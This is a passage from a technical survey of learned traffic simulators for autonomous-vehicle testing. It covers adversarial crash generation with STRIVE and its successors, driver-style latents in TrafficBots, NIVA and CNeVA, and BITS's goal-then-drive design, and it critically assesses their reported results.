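$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{init}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}.$$

The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ pulls cars towards the ego vehicle. The other terms penalise latents that are unlikely under the prior or far from those of the recorded scene, and cars that hit each other or leave the road.

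### How one car becomes the attacker

If the search pulled every car towards the ego vehicle equally, the result would be a pile-up. STRIVE instead weights each car $i$ at each step $t$ by its distance $d_{i,t}$ from the imitated planner, in metres:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i,t} \delta_{i,t}\, d_{i,t}^2, \qquad \delta_{i,t} = \frac{e^{-d_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j,s} e^{-d_{j,s}}}.$$

This weighting is a softmin, which gives most of the weight to the smallest distance. Suppose that at one moment one car is 2 m from the planner and another is 10 m away. Since $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-10} = 0.000045$, their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. Without weights, the search would pull the far car harder, because the slope of $d^2$ is $2d$, which is 20 for the far car and 4 for the near one. With the weights held fixed, the pull is 0.007 on the far car and 4.0 on the near one, so the search moves the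 near car toward the planner and barely affects the far one. At distances of 5 m and 6 m, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and either car could still become the attacker as the search continues.

The same weights set how closely each car must follow the prior. Car $i$'s penalty for unlikely latents is multiplied by a number that falls from 1 to 0.005 as the car's total softmin weight rises from 0 to 1. In the example, the multiplier is 0.9997 for the far car and 0.0053 for the near one, the attacker, so the attacker's penalty for an equally unlikely latent is nearly 190 times smaller. The training recordings contain no collisions, so a collision course is very unlikely under the prior, and Rempe and colleagues found that a large penalty made it hard for any car to reach the ego vehicle.

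STRIVE's ablation suggests that freeing the attacker from the prior produces slightly more crashes but much stranger driving. With the penalty for leaving the recorded scene switched off in both runs, the search caused crashes in 34.6% of scenes when the attacker was free and 30.5% when it was held to the prior like every other car. In the 33 scenes where every version of the search succeeded, the attacker's negative log-likelihood (lower means more typical driving) was 579 when free and 89 when held to the prior. Removing the softmin as well raised crashes to 45.9% of scenes, but many more of them were unavoidable.

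Cars behind the ego vehicle get zero weight, since a rear-end collision is usually the following driver's fault and not the planner's. The search still produced such collisions in several scenes, where a car in front braked suddenly, the planner braked too, and a third car hit the ego vehicle from behind. Rempe and colleagues added another penalty to discourage these cases.

### Checking that the crash was avoidable

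An engineer learns little from a crash that no planner could have prevented, such as one where several cars squeezed the ego vehicle from different sides. STRIVE therefore runs another optimisation after each successful attack. It holds the other cars to their attacking paths and adjusts $z^{\text{plan}}$ to find a likely path for the ego vehicle that avoids every collision. This path runs for 8 seconds instead of 6, so that it does not end just before an inevitable crash. STRIVE considers the scene solvable if it finds such a path and discards the scene otherwise.

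To test this filter, Rempe and colleagues ran their rule-based planner with many settings. In solvable scenes, an average of 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash, compared with 11.8% in scenes where the filter had found no solution. The filter picks out scenes where the crash is easier to avoid, but some crashes in the scenes it rejects are avoidable too.

The test of whether a scenario is solvable can also be too generous, because the optimisation adjusts the whole path at once and can therefore respond to the attack before it begins. In one of the paper's failure cases, the solution is not to enter the roundabout where the crash will happen, although nothing at that point suggests danger. A scenario labelled "solvable" therefore has a safe path, but a driver without foreknowledge might not take it.

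### Results

STRIVE started with 1,200 8-second clips from nuScenes. A filter first sampled 20 futures for each clip and kept fewer than 500 clips, those in which another car might plausibly reach the ego vehicle. One of the two planners replays the recorded ego path without reacting to anything. The other is rule-based, follows lanes and replans five times a second, but cannot change lanes.

| Planner | Scenes | Collisions | Solvable |
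|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | after the search | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based | as recorded | 1.2% | – |
| Rule-based | after the search | 27.4% | 86.8% |

For the rule-based planner, the search ran on 496 scenes and produced about 136 crashes, of which about 118 were solvable. This is about one solvable crash for every ten stretches of recording.

Rempe and colleagues also built a baseline that has no learned prior and directly edits the accelerations of one attacker chosen in advance. The next table covers the 139 scenes in which both methods made the replay planner crash.

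| | Direct editing | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Solvable scenes | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE's attackers drive more gently than the baseline's and more like the recorded cars. Some of this advantage may come from moving all the cars together, since the baseline moves only one and leaves the rest on their recorded paths. The comparison excludes reactive planners because the baseline needed several hours per scene for them.

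### Using the crashes to tune a planner

Rempe and colleagues used the crashes to adjust a few settings of the rule-based planner, such as its top speed and the collision risk it accepts. They tried 432 combinations of settings and measured collisions on held-out scenes.

| Settings chosen on | Collisions, hard scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 68.6% | 4.6% |
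| Ordinary and hard scenes together | 51.4% | 6.0% |
| Each kind separately, with a switch | 54.3% | 4.6% |

Tuning the planner on ordinary and hard scenes together made it safer in the hard scenes but more dangerous in ordinary driving. The crashes that remained in the hard scenes also happened at higher speed, 13.9 m/s instead of 10.5 m/s. Adding a second group of settings for dangerous moments kept most of the safety gain without harming ordinary driving. A small network uses the last 2 seconds of traffic to decide when to switch settings, and it did as well as a version that always switched 2 seconds before the planned crash.

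The hard-scene percentages are all whole multiples of one thirty-fifth, so the test may have included as few as 35 scenes. If so, the planner went from 24 crashes to 18 or 19, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. Rempe and colleagues had also discarded every scene in which all 432 combinations crashed. They report no new search against the retuned planner, so the table shows that it handles attacks aimed at earlier versions but gives little evidence of how easily a new attack would succeed.

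The search was more useful for revealing a fault that tuning could not fix. The planner could not leave its lane, so it usually crashed, whatever its settings, when the attacker came head-on or from behind.

### How much a found crash proves

The 27.4% measures how often an optimiser succeeded in making the planner crash in scenes chosen because a crash looked possible, so it doesn't estimate how often the planner would crash on the road. A longer search or a weaker prior penalty would raise the figure even if the planner stayed the same.

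Some forms of accelerated testing can estimate real risk. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that applied importance sampling to cars cutting in. If a tester makes sudden cut-ins a hundred times as common as in real traffic, the tester counts each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash, and the total is an unbiased estimate of the real rate. STRIVE has no such correction, because nobody knows how much more often its search produces a given crash than real traffic would.

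STRIVE also has no independent standard of plausibility, because the same traffic model is used to generate the scene, penalise unlikely driving and determine whether a safe path existed. Some attacking cars cut across ground where no car should drive. A parked car pulling out is realistic but hard to produce, because the training data contain few examples.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers brake increasingly hard as the impact approaches, while STRIVE's attackers mostly keep accelerating into the ego vehicle and show little sign of an emergency response. The average acceleration of 0.98 m/s² in Rempe and colleagues' comparison does not capture this difference, because it measures how strongly a car accelerates or brakes without distinguishing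 between the two. STRIVE's mix of crash types also differed from American crash statistics. CrashSim, the paper's own method, matches both real driver behavior and the crash statistics better, which is expected because it uses real crash cases and those same statistics to steer a diffusion model.

### Later methods

Rahmani and colleagues describe the field's shared difficulty as finding scenes that expose failures but could still happen. Most of STRIVE's successors from 2025 and 2026 are designed to make the scenes more plausible without losing too much of their ability to expose failures.

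Many methods replace the CVAE with a diffusion model and use guidance, which nudges the path towards a goal at each step as the model turns noise into motion. Safe-Sim, described in Chang (2026), *Towards Scalable Simulation for Human-Centered Autonomy*, guides one car towards the ego vehicle while other guidance terms keep vehicles on their routes and apart from each other. It can use STRIVE's softmin to choose the attacker. The attacker replans twice a second, so it responds to the planner, whereas the paths in a finished STRIVE scene are fixed. A tester can also request a particular type of collision by sketching a rough path. Safe-Sim adds some noise to this path, then removes the noise to produce plausible driving.

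With STRIVE's rule-based planner on nuScenes, Safe-Sim caused collisions in 43.2% of scenes and STRIVE in 36.4%. Safe-Sim's acceleration and jerk were closer to those in recorded driving, with a distance of 0.38 against STRIVE's 0.85, and it took 104 seconds against 427. These improvements in realism and speed are more convincing than the difference in collisions, because the percentages would fit a test of only 44 scenes, with 19 crashes for Safe-Sim and 16 for STRIVE. The attacker left the road equally often under both methods. Chang reports that some of Safe-Sim's crashes are not the planner's fault.

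In Li and colleagues' comparison of six methods on 100 nuScenes scenes, STRIVE caused the most collisions, but its realism rating fell from 0.62 with two controlled cars to 0.14 with ten, while RiskFlow's fell from 0.92 to 0.58. These ratings are relative to the best and worst results in the experiments, so they are meaningful only within that comparison. RiskFlow was also about twice as fast as the quickest diffusion method, because it generates actions in a single step and applies its guidance afterwards.

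The collision figures are a poor measure of attacks on a planner, because they count crashes between any two cars. RiskFlow's unguided model produced a collision in 44% to 51% of scenes. Adding guidance towards collisions to the guidance that keeps cars on the road raised the rate by only one or two percentage points. Most of RiskFlow's crashes therefore seem to be ordinary errors of the traffic model.

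Another approach is to learn from examples of dangerous driving. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that real drivers don't try to hit anyone. They collected about 500 dangerous scenes from real driving logs and roughly 10,000 simulated ones, then trained a network to move latents from the prior to the region where the encoder places dangerous scenes. Stopping partway gives a less dangerous scene. Training doesn't involve a planner, which makes it simpler but also means that the scenes don't target a particular planner's weaknesses.

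Gong and colleagues ran STRIVE's search on the same CVAE. Their method produced a near miss (less than 3 seconds from hitting the car ahead) in 45.8% of scenes, and 1.6% of cars collided. STRIVE produced a near miss in 30.2% of scenes, and 7.0% of cars collided. Gong and colleagues suspect that the prior restrains STRIVE's search too weakly. But the test favors their method, because the real dangerous scenes contain no collisions and the metrics treat a collision as a failure, whereas STRIVE is designed to cause one.

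*RCG* (2025) also draws on real crashes, and increased the share of near misses and of collisions that the ego vehicle starts. *Adv-BMT* (2025) chooses a collision as the last frame and predicts the attacker's path backwards from it, so it needs no search.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) address fault in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, CARS, starts from a diffusion model of traffic and fine-tunes the attacker by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It aims for crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided, using the model of such a driver from United Nations Regulation 157. It also reselects the attacking car at every step, and the attacker changes in 12% to 16% of rollouts.

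By that standard, 88.7% of CARS's crashes on nuScenes were the tested planner's fault, about twice the share of the best competing method. STRIVE's crashes rarely met the standard with any of the three reference drivers that Xiao and colleagues tried. The original paper reported that 86.8% of scenes were solvable, but a STRIVE solution can begin to evade before the attack starts, while a reference driver has to react to it. The planners also differed. The new standard is biased too, because the reference drivers respond mainly by braking, so a crash avoidable only by steering may count as nobody's fault. This may partly explain why CARS's share fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts.

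*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests of two of its generated scenes on a closed road, with 15 runs of each, using a real self-driving vehicle at reduced speed. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 60%. These failures cannot be artefacts of a traffic model, but the staged runs do not show how often a vehicle would meet either situation in traffic.

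## Giving each driver a lasting style: TrafficBots and later models

A tester may want to know how a planner handles an impatient driver in the next lane. TrafficSim is awkward for this because its latents last only half a second. Each latent in STRIVE covers a car's whole future, but that one vector describes the route, the speed and everything else about the path, so changing it can change all of them.

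*TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) splits this uncertainty into two parts, a destination and a "personality", and holds both fixed for the whole rollout. The destination is where on the map the driver is heading, and the personality, a latent vector of 16 numbers, describes how the driver gets there. Zhang and colleagues argue that once the destination is settled, a driver's style won't change within a few seconds. Because the two parts are separate, a tester can send the same driver left instead of straight on. Because both stay fixed, the model should also learn to link sudden braking to events on the road rather than to a change in the driver.

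### Why a destination differs from a goal

Driving datasets don't record where road users intended to go, so earlier forecasting models used each road user's position at the end of the recording as its goal. If the recording ends while a car is waiting at a red light and a pedestrian is halfway over a crossing, those positions become their goals, although neither intended to stay there. A model trained with these goals can learn to stop cars when they reach them, without using the state of the light. In a rollout, the car may then stop even when the light is green.

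TrafficBots instead extends each path beyond the end of the recording. For a car in a lane, a program randomly picks one of the lanes that follow it and repeats this several times. For a pedestrian, the program extends the walk at constant velocity and picks the nearest road edge. The destination is the piece of map found this way, at most about 20 m long. After reaching its destination, a driver continues without one.

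The destination probably still carries some information about the light. A car that got a green light was further down the road when the recording ended, so its destination tends to be further away. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* makes this point about goals, whose distance from the start can reveal how long a driver had to wait.

### How TrafficBots moves the traffic

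The model encodes the map once, before the rollout begins. Then, every tenth of a second, it does the following:

1. For each road user, it gathers relevant information from the map and the traffic lights using attention, which weights each input by its relevance.
2. It does the same across road users, so that each one can react to the others.
3. A recurrent unit adds a memory of the road user's past.
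4. A small network adds the destination and the personality.
5. The model outputs an acceleration and a turning rate, and a simple motion formula computes the next position.

Many forecasting models redraw the map from each road user's viewpoint, so 64 road users need 64 maps. TrafficBots uses one shared map in common coordinates. The drawback is that the network has to infer that a lane lies ahead of one car and to the left of another. With a standard encoding of direction, the network was not sensitive enough to which way things pointed. Zhang and colleagues replaced that encoding with the sines and cosines of whole multiples of the angle, and vehicle collisions fell from 13.8% to 11.5%. The model has fewer than 3 million parameters, and one consumer graphics card can run 16 scenes of 64 road users in parallel at about 10 milliseconds a step.

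The personality comes from a CVAE whose posterior network sees the whole 9-second recording. Leaving out the weights on its terms, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \max\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\, c\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dest}}.$$

The first term compares the recording with a rollout that uses the recorded driver's destination and a personality drawn from the posterior. The last term trains a classifier that predicts the destination from the map and the road user's own past. The constant $c$, set to 0.01, is an allowance of "free nats" (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). The loss penalizes the posterior only when it differs from the prior by more than this allowance. Once everyone has a destination and a personality, the rollout contains no further randomness.

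### When the personality memorises the recording

Zhang and colleagues trained reduced versions on the Waymo data. In the next table, "without future" is the displacement error of the best of six attempts when the model is given only the past. The other columns come from a single rollout, with destination and personality taken from the full recording. The two errors cover different sets of road users, so they are comparable only within a column.

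| Version | Error without future | Error with future | Collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.49 m | 0.80 m | 11.5% | 1.31% |
| No personality | 1.66 m | 1.29 m | 13.6% | 1.50% |
| Looser KL term | 1.65 m | 0.47 m | 12.9% | 1.56% |
| No destination | 1.53 m | 0.74 m | 11.8% | 1.29% |
| Goal as destination | 1.47 m | 0.78 m | 12.3% | 1.35% |
| Goal, kept after arrival | 1.57 m | 0.79 m | 15.1% | 1.40% |

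In the third row, the looser KL term lets the posterior encode more of the recorded future in the 16 numbers. The rollout comes much closer to the recording, but prediction becomes about as poor as with no personality. The cars also run more red lights and collide more often, even when they have information from the recorded future. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to memorise instead of drive. A variant that redraws the personality at every step, as TrafficSim does, shows the same pattern.

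The evidence that the destination helps is weaker. Removing it changed little, and giving the fully trained model every driver's recorded destination did not change its best-of-six error of 1.29 m. Over 8 seconds, the destination seems to matter more for control than for accuracy. Replacing it with a goal slightly improved prediction but made the cars slightly worse at following the rules. These differences are small, and the table has no error bars. The goal does clear harm only when the model keeps it after the driver has reached it. The share of cars that stop for no reason then rises from 19.1% to 23.3%, which fits with the model having learned to stop at goals.

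To guard against memorisation, Zhang and colleagues test a simulator twice, with and without the recorded future. Log replay would score perfectly on the first test, so a good result there is weak evidence on its own. In the second test, the model has to infer each driver's destination and personality from the past, and at least one of its rollouts should resemble what happened.

Judged by both tests, the full model still retains a good deal of information from the recording. When given the recorded future, it comes within 0.96 m of the recorded path in one attempt, while without it the best of six attempts is 1.29 m away. Supplying only the recorded destinations or only the recorded traffic lights hardly changes the 1.29 m figure, so most of the gap probably comes from the personality. That part of the gap will reflect both real driving style and details of the particular recording. Neither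 test covers a planner that departs from the recording, because there is then no recorded path to compare with.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* explains why reconstruction alone cannot show whether a latent captures a driver's lasting traits. Suppose half of all cars meet a red light and 2% of drivers ignore lights. If the latent means "stop" or "go", the model can reproduce every recording perfectly, but in simulation it draws the latent independently of the light, so its cars run half of the red lights they meet. If the latent means "obeys lights" or "ignores lights", reconstruction is equally good, and only 2% of the cars that meet a red light run it. A tighter KL term favours this second latent because it carries only 0.10 nats of information, compared with 0.69 for "stop" or "go".

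The paper's fix is to draw some of the latents from the prior during training. These latents have no corresponding recorded path, so a second network, trained to distinguish simulated driving from real driving, supplies the training signal. On the Waymo data, a model trained only on latents from the recorded future had collisions in 35.1% of segments. Adding latents from the prior reduced this to 4.2%, compared with 1.2% in the recordings. Both models had the same displacement error, 1.12 m for the best of 16 rollouts, so that measure did not reflect the difference in collisions.

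Zhang, Sakaridis and Van Gool (2024), in *TrafficBots V1.5*, used a milder version of this, drawing latents from the prior in 10% of training episodes. They also raised the free allowance from 0.01 to 1 nat, which lets the personality hold more information. The model scored 0.6988 for realism in Waymo's 2024 challenge, compared with 0.7564 for the best entry, even though the team kept only the 32 rollouts with the fewest collisions out of every 128. They suspect, but did not test, that the CVAE and its distance-based losses caused the lower score, since models that predict motion tokens produced varied traffic without any personality or goal.

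### NIVA: a style and an intention

Latent variables need not lower realism that much. NIVA, the 2025 model by Lu and colleagues, also gives each driver a lasting style, and scored 0.7543. It replaces the place on the map with a discrete intention, one of six codes that the model learns for itself. For driver $n$, with map $M$, it generates traffic as follows:

$$b_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad z_n \sim \mathrm{Cat}(\pi),$$
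$$s_{t,n} \sim p(s_{t,n} \mid \text{past}, z_n), \qquad o_{t,n} \sim p(o_{t,n} \mid S_t, M, b_n).$$

The style $b_n$ is continuous because drivers can be more or less hasty. The intention $z_n$ is discrete, which avoids averaging a left turn with going straight. TrafficBots reports that its model suffered from such averaging when it had no destination. From the past and the intention, NIVA first drafts a hidden motion state $s_{t,n}$ for each driver. It then refines the draft using the map, the other drivers' drafts $S_t$ and the style, and produces the position $o_{t,n}$. At each refinement, the style determines how much the network scales and shifts the features $x$, giving $\alpha(b_n) \odot x + \beta(b_n)$.

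In training, NIVA has to infer both latents from recorded driving. For the intention, it computes how well each code explains the recorded path and turns the results into probabilities:

$$q(z_n = k) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \log p(o_{t,n} \mid \text{past}, z_n = k)\Big).$$

If a path had log-likelihoods of −10, −12 and −15 under three codes, the codes' probabilities would be 88%, 12% and 1%. A network infers the style from the path's past and future. The loss is the usual variational one, with a KL penalty for each latent. Training alternates between updating the intention probabilities and updating the network.

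NIVA has 1.0 million parameters and a displacement error of 1.41 m, compared with 1.88 m for TrafficBots V1.5. Lu and colleagues report no version without the latents, so the latents' contribution is unknown. They also did not repeat the double test, although NIVA's style encoder receives the recorded future and could memorise it. Severe memorisation seems unlikely given the realism score, because the challenge requires rollouts with styles drawn from the prior.

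The evidence that users can control a driver's behavior is one scene drawn six times. Three different intentions send a car into one of two exit lanes on the left or straight ahead. Changing the style makes the car's path longer, which Lu and colleagues describe as more aggressive. A longer path in 8 seconds means faster driving, but they don't measure following distance, braking or willingness to yield. A user would also need trial and error to find which changes in style make a car more aggressive, a difficulty that Rahmani and colleagues see in latent controls generally.

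### Rewards as controls

One solution is to define the controls before training. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *CtRL-Sim*, scored recorded Waymo driving on reaching the goal, avoiding other vehicles and staying off the road edge. Their model first predicts the total reward $G$ that a driver will collect from now on, then chooses an action that fits it. To change the driving, a user tilts the predicted distribution:

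$$p'(G) \propto p(G)\, e^{\kappa G}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to a crash, which has value −1, and 99% to no crash, which has value 0. With $\kappa = -3$, the weight of the crash grows from 0.01 to 0.20, and its probability rises to 17%. A positive $\kappa$ makes crashes rarer.

Each kind of behaviour improved fairly steadily as Rowe and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from −25 to 25. But the recordings contain little bad driving to imitate, and lowering $\kappa$ from 10 to −10 raised the collision rate only from 8.7% to 10.0% when one simulated driver met a separately controlled car. After half an hour of further training on 3,500 artificial collision scenes, the same change raised it from 18.5% to 33.8%. The extra training gave $\kappa$ a much larger effect, but it also made the driver more dangerous at the careful setting ($\kappa = 10$) and made its motion match recorded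 driving less closely.

CNeVA, introduced by Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, combines four named rewards with a lasting latent for each driver. The rewards are safety, map, speed and acceleration. All are penalties, so a higher speed reward means slower driving. For each recorded driver, the method adds up each reward over the 8 seconds, with later steps counting slightly less. It then subtracts the average for drivers on the same map and rescales the result to give four standardised totals, $\tilde G_n$.

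The latent $\lambda_n$ stands for how much the driver cares about each reward. Its prior is a standard Gaussian, and the model multiplies this by $e^{\lambda_n \cdot \tilde G_n}$, which favours preferences that fit the driving. Completing the square gives the posterior without any encoder network:

$$-\tfrac12\|\lambda_n\|^2 + \lambda_n \cdot \tilde G_n = -\tfrac12\|\lambda_n - \tilde G_n\|^2 + \text{const} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q(\lambda_n) = \mathcal{N}(\tilde G_n, I).$$

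The latent is the driver's four totals plus random noise. The noise is about as large as the differences between drivers, so the four numbers together can carry at most about 2 bits of information about the recording, far too little to store a path. But the totals can still reflect a driver's circumstances rather than preferences. A driver held up by a red light gets a high value for the speed reward and looks like someone who prefers to go slowly. Subtracting the map's average does not distinguish that driver from one who met a green light.

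The generator is a flow model, which turns noise into a path by small steps. In training, it sees a mixture $x_s = (1-s)\,y + s\,\varepsilon$ of a recorded movement $y$ and noise $\varepsilon$, and learns to predict the direction $\varepsilon - y$. In simulation, it starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in ten steps. Training hides random subsets of the four rewards, so a user can request caution and leave everything else open. Guidance then exaggerates the effect of the request:

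$$\tilde v = (1+w)\, v(\lambda) - w\, v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction with no request. If a request changes some part of the prediction from 2 to 3, guidance with $w = 1.5$ makes it 4.5.

### How far the controls turn

CNeVA scored 0.7145 for realism on the 2025 test, with guidance and selection from 128 rollouts. The best token model in the paper's comparison scored 0.7855. To measure control, Lu and colleagues increased the requested value of a single reward by one unit and recorded how much that reward changed.

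| Reward | No request | Latent only | Latent and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.66 |
| Map | +0.06 | +0.24 | +0.61 |
| Speed | −3.33 | +3.21 | +8.15 |
| Acceleration | +4.77 | +4.19 | +8.76 |

Speed responds best to requests. Lu and colleagues call the responses without a request near zero, but this isn't true for speed and acceleration. With the latent alone, acceleration responds no better than it does without a request, so the effect on acceleration depends on guidance.

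The safety response is consistent but probably very small. The gain of 0.66 is about 3% of the safety total's standard deviation among recorded drivers, which is about 19. This comparison is rough, because CNeVA also gives less weight to distant hazards, which may shrink the spread. Making the request five times as strong raised the gain only to 0.85. The map control is doubtful, because its gain of 0.61 becomes −0.12 when the measure is simply how far drivers stay on the road. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction of the map's average, but that average should cancel out between two rollouts of the same scene.

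A large response can also be misleading. An early version of CNeVA gained 51.3 on the speed reward, six times as much as the final version, by bringing cars almost to a halt. Its road users moved at 61% of the recorded speed. In the final version, road users moved at 94.7% of the recorded speed when slower driving was requested, and at 89.1% when the request was five times as strong. When safety was requested, they moved at 97.9% of the recorded speed, so they did not become safer merely by slowing down.

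All these requests were for more caution, and Lu and colleagues report none for aggression. They measured the responses in open loop, so it is also unknown whether a requested style lasts through a closed-loop rollout.

In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) took driving styles from volunteers instead of inferring them from traffic recordings. Fifteen people in a driving simulator drove each of their routes three times, with instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. PersonaDrive looks up how the volunteers handled similar moments in the chosen style and uses those examples to plan its own path. Its average speed rose by 19.8% from the conservative to the aggressive setting. The setting clearly affected its driving, although people told to drive aggressively in a simulator may exaggerate. Srewa and colleagues tested each simulated driver alone, as the ego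 vehicle, and not as background traffic.

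## Choosing a goal, then driving to it: BITS

Most of the models so far store a driver's intention in a latent vector, which nobody can interpret until the decoder turns it into a path. *BITS* (Bi-level Imitation for Traffic Simulation; Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead represents the intention as a location on the map. The model first chooses where a car will be in 2 seconds, then works out how to drive there.

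A car nearing a junction may turn, carry on or stop. Once we know where it will be in 2 seconds, it has few sensible ways to get there. Xu and colleagues therefore put all the randomness into the choice of goal. They report that the driving stage needed no randomness, though they give no figures.

The split should also reduce the amount of training data needed. Steering to a point 15 m ahead and slightly to the right is much the same task in a gentle bend, a lane change or a detour round a parked van, so in BITS every recorded car helps to train the same steering skill. Only the choice of goal depends heavily on the particular street. A one-level model has to learn the choice and the steering together in each situation.

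### From an image to a movement

BITS controls each car separately, and repeats these steps every half second:

1. It draws a bird's-eye image of the car's surroundings, 224 pixels square at half a metre per pixel. Some layers of the image show the map, and others show where every vehicle was over the past second.
2. The goal network gives each pixel a probability that the car will be there in 2 seconds. It also gives each pixel a small offset, because half a metre is coarse, and a heading.
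3. BITS draws 50 goals from these probabilities. For each one, a controller outputs a speed and a change of heading for each of the next 20 tenths of a second.
4. Another network predicts one path for each neighbouring vehicle.
5. A filter compares the 50 plans with the predicted paths and the map, and picks the plan with the lowest cost.
6. The car drives the first half second of that plan.

The controller is deterministic, so the same goal in the same scene always gives the same plan. A unicycle model turns its outputs into positions:

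$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k\cos\theta_k\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + v_k\sin\theta_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \Delta\theta_k.$$

Training compares these positions with the recorded ones and, as in TrafficSim, sends the errors back to the earlier outputs that caused them. Unlike TrafficSim's training, it covers only one 2-second plan at a time, so the car never has to replan from where its own driving has taken it. BITS is therefore still behaviour cloning and prone to compounding error. Xu and colleagues added the filter to deal with the unfamiliar situations that result.

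### One choice among three goals

The filter adds up two costs, with a weight of 10 on collisions and 1 on leaving the road. For a gap of $d$ metres between two vehicles (negative if they overlap), the collision cost is

$$C_{\text{coll}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,d+4}}.$$

The off-road cost counts the pixels between the car and the drivable area, up to a maximum.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s behind a van that has begun to slow down, and BITS has sampled three goals for the car. The table shows the plan for each goal at its worst moment.

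| Goal in 2 seconds | Probability | Gap to the van | Off the road | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, same speed | 60% | −0.5 m | 0 | 0.29 |
| 18 m ahead, on the verge | 5% | 1 m | 1 m (2 pixels) | 2.07 |
| 14 m ahead, braking | 35% | 5.5 m | 0 | 0.001 |

The filter selects braking. The probabilities affect only which goals BITS draws, not which one the filter selects. With 50 draws, even a goal with a probability of 2% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once, and the filter will select it if it scores best.

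With these numbers, the car would hit the van rather than drive a metre onto the verge, because the published collision cost is small even when vehicles overlap. The balance may seldom matter in practice. When Xu and colleagues varied the weights, the overall failure rate was not sensitive to their ratio.

The neighbour predictor uses only the scene so far, so it gives the same paths whichever plan the filter is checking. It cannot predict that a car behind will brake if the car being planned for pulls out. Its predictions also get worse further into the future. When Xu and colleagues trained the whole system with a horizon of 5 seconds instead of 2, the share of cars that crashed or left the road on the Lyft data rose from 9.97% to 23.86%, and at 8 seconds it reached 32.39%. They blame wrong predictions of the neighbours, but the goals were also further away in those runs, and the experiment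 does not separate the two causes.

### A map of goals instead of a latent

A goal map can represent both outcomes at the earlier junction, where half the cars go straight on and half turn right. Training rewards the network for the probability it assigns to the pixel where the recorded car ended up, so it learns to put half the probability on each destination. It assigns almost none to the kerb between them, because no car ended up there.

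A CVAE with a Gaussian latent has to produce the same two outcomes from a distribution with a single peak. If its decoder is continuous, as neural networks normally are, some latents between those for "straight on" and those for "right" must decode to places in between, though a good decoder keeps that region of latents small. A goal map avoids this problem, and it needs no encoder that could memorise the recording and no weight $\beta$ to tune. An engineer can also see the two peaks on the map and choose one.

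However, the map holds less information than a latent can. It has one heading per pixel, so it can't represent two cars that pass through the same spot in different directions. It also doesn't capture a driver's style. BITS draws new goals every half second, so a driver far from a junction can keep changing plans, as in TrafficSim. Because every car has its own map, two cars at a crossing can both choose to go, and only the filter can stop them.

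Separate control lets an outside planner drive the ego vehicle, which is useful in practice. NVlabs' *Traffic Behavior Simulation (tbsim)*, the published code for BITS, has a setting that does this while BITS drives everyone else. NVIDIA said in *Simulating Realistic Traffic Behavior with a Bi-Level Imitation Learning AI Model* that it aimed to build BITS into DRIVE Sim, its simulator for developers of self-driving cars.

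### How much of the stability comes from the filter

Xu and colleagues ran three versions of BITS on 100 scenes from each of two datasets, for 20 seconds per scene. The first always took the most likely goal, the second drew one goal at random, and the third was the full method with the filter. A car failed if it collided or spent more than a second off the road.

| Version | Failures, Lyft | Failures, nuScenes |
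|---|---|---|
| Most likely goal | 20.71% | 13.24% |
| One sampled goal | 25.37% | 14.72% |
| Sampled goals and filter | 9.97% | 6.63% |
| Recorded traffic | 18.36% | 11.99% |

Sampling gives the traffic its variety, but without the filter it makes driving less safe. Adding the filter cuts failures by 61% on Lyft (15.4 percentage points) and 55% on nuScenes (8.1 points). A few lines of hand-written cost function therefore account for much of the stability of a method presented as imitation, especially on Lyft.

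Using two levels also reduces failures. SimNet, a one-level behaviour cloner with the same type of image encoder, failed for 38.35% of cars on Lyft and 24.58% on nuScenes. Before any filtering, BITS with the most likely goal had 46% fewer failures than SimNet on both datasets. The filter needs varied samples to choose from. When Xu and colleagues added it to a one-level model based on a CVAE, failures fell from 49.76% to 9.84% on nuScenes but did not fall on Lyft, where the model's samples were nearly identical.

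The claim that BITS needs less data has weaker support. Xu and colleagues point to its good results on nuScenes, by far the smaller dataset, but they did not train it on different amounts of data from the same dataset. The two datasets also differ in streets, traffic and label quality.

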